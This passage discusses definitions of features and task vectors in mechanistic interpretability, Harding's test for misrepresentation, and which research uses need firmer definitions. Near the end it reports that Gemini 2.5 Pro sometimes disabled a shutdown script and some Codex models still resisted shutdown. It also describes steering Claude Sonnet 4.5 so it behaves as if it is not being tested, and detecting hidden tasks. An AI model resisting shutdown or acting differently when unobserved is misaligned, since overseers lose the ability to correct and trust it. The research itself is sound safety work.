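*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls for more formal foundations and describes satisfying definitions of a "feature" as elusive. It concedes that "even confused concepts can be pragmatically useful", but it also reports that larger sparse autoencoders often split one direction into several narrower ones. Researchers dispute whether this is a problem, and without a definition of a feature they cannot tell whether the method has failed or has found finer detail.

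Two groups that disagree about whether a model has a task vector for counting cannot refute each other unless they share a rule for identifying one. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability.

Researchers can share a rule without assuming that the network has a single correct description. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the search for "One True Decomposition". Biologists choose whether to study cells, organs or whole organisms according to what they want to explain, without treating one level as the real one. On this view, split features may be a legitimate finer description. This weakens the case for one definition of task vectors, but each group still needs to state which definition it uses,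 as in the four-part specification of Yao and colleagues.

Williams and colleagues also describe a case where conceptual work changed experiments. In 2023, researchers used a model's hidden states to decode whether a statement was true, and presented this as reading the model's beliefs. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the decoders generalized poorly and that a belief has to influence behavior. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and used interventions to test whether the decoded information affected the output. The philosophers had supplied a clear criterion, which requires much less than a formal definition does.

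Even some defenders of complete understanding do not insist on a definition first. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal that Nanda's team abandoned, argues that people who know why a method works can better tell when it will stop working. It admits to having no watertight definition of "full understanding" but argues that progress can be measured anyway. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests, so researchers can start with weaker tests and gradually tighten them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which criticizes the pragmatic position, raises the worry that researchers will not tighten them. It argues that when understanding and performance compete as measures of success, performance wins, and only research that improves performance survives.

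### When does a state represent something?

Philosophers have long asked a similar question about brains. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the answers into three levels. An internal state may carry information about something, carry it in a form that the system could use, or affect what the system does. They do not rank the levels, because each suits different research. But the first level cannot account for errors. When someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image reaches for an object, they reach to the wrong side, even though their visual system carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's.

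In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) holds that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. Harding turns each requirement into an experiment.

To test whether a model's state contains information about a property, a researcher checks whether a probe can predict the property on new inputs. To test whether the model uses that information, the researcher changes the state so that probes predict the property with less certainty, then checks whether the output gets worse. The change must leave other properties almost untouched, because otherwise the output might get worse for an unrelated reason.

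The test for misrepresentation corrects the state instead. Let h be the hidden state, a(h) the state after the change, g(h) a probe's prediction and p the true answer, written as probabilities. The change is a correction if

KL(p ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(p ‖ g(h))

for every successful probe g that could plausibly resemble how later layers read the state. Predictions about other properties must again stay almost the same. The state misrepresented the property if the correction improves the output. Suppose that a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Changing the state so that probes identify a noun should then make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

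In practice, nobody can test every plausible probe or control for every other property. Harding therefore treats representation as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on what researchers want to explain.

### Can a task vector be wrong about the task?

The evidence in earlier sections mainly concerns information and use. The concept of misrepresentation is harder to apply, because most definitions don't allow a task vector to be wrong. If researchers average hidden states over antonym prompts, the result is the antonym vector by definition. If they define a task vector by its performance, as Yang and colleagues do, a vector that produces the wrong answers is not a task vector.

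A model's hidden state on a particular prompt can misrepresent the task. Suppose a model completes "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" with "gloomy". Its hidden state may encode the synonym task, or it may encode the antonym task while later layers fail to carry it out. Harding's test can distinguish these explanations. If replacing the task part of the state with the antonym vector makes "light" more likely, the state probably misrepresented the task. If it makes no difference, the later layers are probably at fault. The same test could show why Pythia 12B does badly on the previous-letter task even with examples.

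Hendel and colleagues deliberately caused this kind of error by inserting the vector for "-ing" forms into prompts with past-tense examples. This shows that misrepresentation is possible, but copying states is a weak way to diagnose errors that occur naturally. Harding points out that the method assumes the copied state represents its own input correctly. Todd and colleagues made this assumption more likely to hold by keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. The copied state may also carry over the prompt's format, which would violate the condition that other properties stay the same.

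Calling a state wrong also requires a standard of correctness, which in the coin example could be either the actual coin or the posterior. After heads, heads, tails, the posterior probability of coin A is 0.8, so the task part of an ideal observer's state is 0.6u. One in five sequences that begin this way comes from coin B. On those sequences, changing the task part to −u would lower the predicted chance of heads from 0.68 to coin B's 0.2. By Harding's test, the original state misrepresented the coin, even though the state reflected the best possible inference from the evidence. Judged against the posterior, the state was correct. Harding's formula works with either choice of p, so a definition of task vectors has to specify which one to use.

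The choice affects how we read the persona results. Judged by the posterior, the weight on psychopathy was probably too low after 16 psychopathic statements, because it rose so slowly. Researchers could raise the weight to 1 and see whether the model then predicts the persona's answers better. Opiełka and colleagues' prompts, which give three antonym examples followed by two translations, may have no correct task, in which case neither "sweet" nor its French translation is a mistake.

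*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a further problem, raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state occurs on all antonym prompts and on a few synonym prompts. It could represent antonyms, with occasional errors, or it could represent "antonyms or this kind of synonym" without any errors. The state's causes alone do not determine which it represents. The paper answers that what a state represents also depends on the later systems that use it. If later layers always respond to the state by producing opposites, it represents the antonym task, and its appearance on synonym prompts is an error. The data-based definition instead uses the list of training tasks to determine what the vectors can represent, but a pretrained language model has no such list.

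### Which uses need more than a working definition?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, distinguish control from prediction. They accept a minimal notion of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, even though with unrestricted maps almost any network implements almost any algorithm. It still identifies interventions that change the output in the way the algorithm specifies, and this is enough for control. Predicting behavior on new inputs or after further training requires more than this minimal notion. The table extends the distinction to task vectors.

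| Use | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| Steering, with direct checks of the output | A procedure that others can repeat |
| Measuring how a model behaves under steering | Evidence that the vector changes nothing else relevant to the measurement |
| Detecting a task chosen in advance | Known error rates on the relevant prompts |
| Concluding that a model is not pursuing a task | Evidence that the model cannot pursue the task without the vector |
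| Applying a finding to another model | A rule for finding the corresponding vector, and evidence that the finding recurs |

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment belongs in the second row. The 8% was supposed to show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Checking the model's behavior would have been enough only if the goal had been just to make it act as if nobody was testing it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the vector could also contain concepts related to misalignment and so cause the bad behavior itself, although they doubt it did. One check would be to subtract the vector in situations the model already takes to be real. If misbehavior rises there too, subtracting it does more than remove suspicion. So their main example of pragmatic research also depends on what the vector represents.

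It is harder to draw conclusions from a task vector's absence. Steering experiments show that a model tends to perform the task if the vector is present. To conclude from the vector's absence that a model is not pursuing the task, we need the converse, that if the model is pursuing the task, the vector is present. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample in their eight-layer transformers, which learned tasks from examples even though no inserted vector worked much better than chance.

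Even a fairly good detector leaves some doubt. In a 2025 interview, Robert Wiblin summarized Nanda's hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, alongside other techniques. That would catch about 81% of cases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is pursuing some hidden task, and that the detector never gives false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.19) / (0.10 × 0.19 + 0.90) ≈ 2.1%.

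Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors with default settings recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy in 53% of the cases they tested. With a miss rate of 53%, the chance would fall only to 5.6%. These were also familiar tasks for which the researchers had examples, and researchers can't look for the vector of a task that nobody has thought of.

Posterior alignment (P3) would support a stronger inference, because a weight near zero would mean that the model assigns the task a low probability. This would hold only for listed tasks and only in layers where P3 is true. A definition still cannot remove all doubt. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that being certain of any answer about a model also requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it.

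Geiger and colleagues illustrate generalization with a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces share the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child has learned a general rule for comparing the two relations, we can expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. A description that fits only the shapes and faces already tested would not justify this prediction. They suggest that researchers can use an algorithm to predict new behavior only if they have located it in parts of the network that the network uses to handle new inputs. An antonym vector that works on open questions but points in a different direction for multiple choice does not yet meet this standard, even within one model.

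Another uncertainty is whether an explanation of one model's behavior applies to other models. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied. Some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation, which involved no vectors, did not predict their behavior.

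To compare task vectors across models, researchers also have to decide which vector in one model corresponds to which in the other. They cannot copy an antonym vector between models with different coordinates, and the same extraction procedure may find the task in one model and miss it in the other. For models trained on the same known tasks, the data-based definition can avoid this problem by assigning each task a vector in each model. The weights on these vectors do not depend on the coordinates, so a claim such as "after four examples, the weight on the correct task is 0.9" has the same meaning in both models, and researchers can test it in both.
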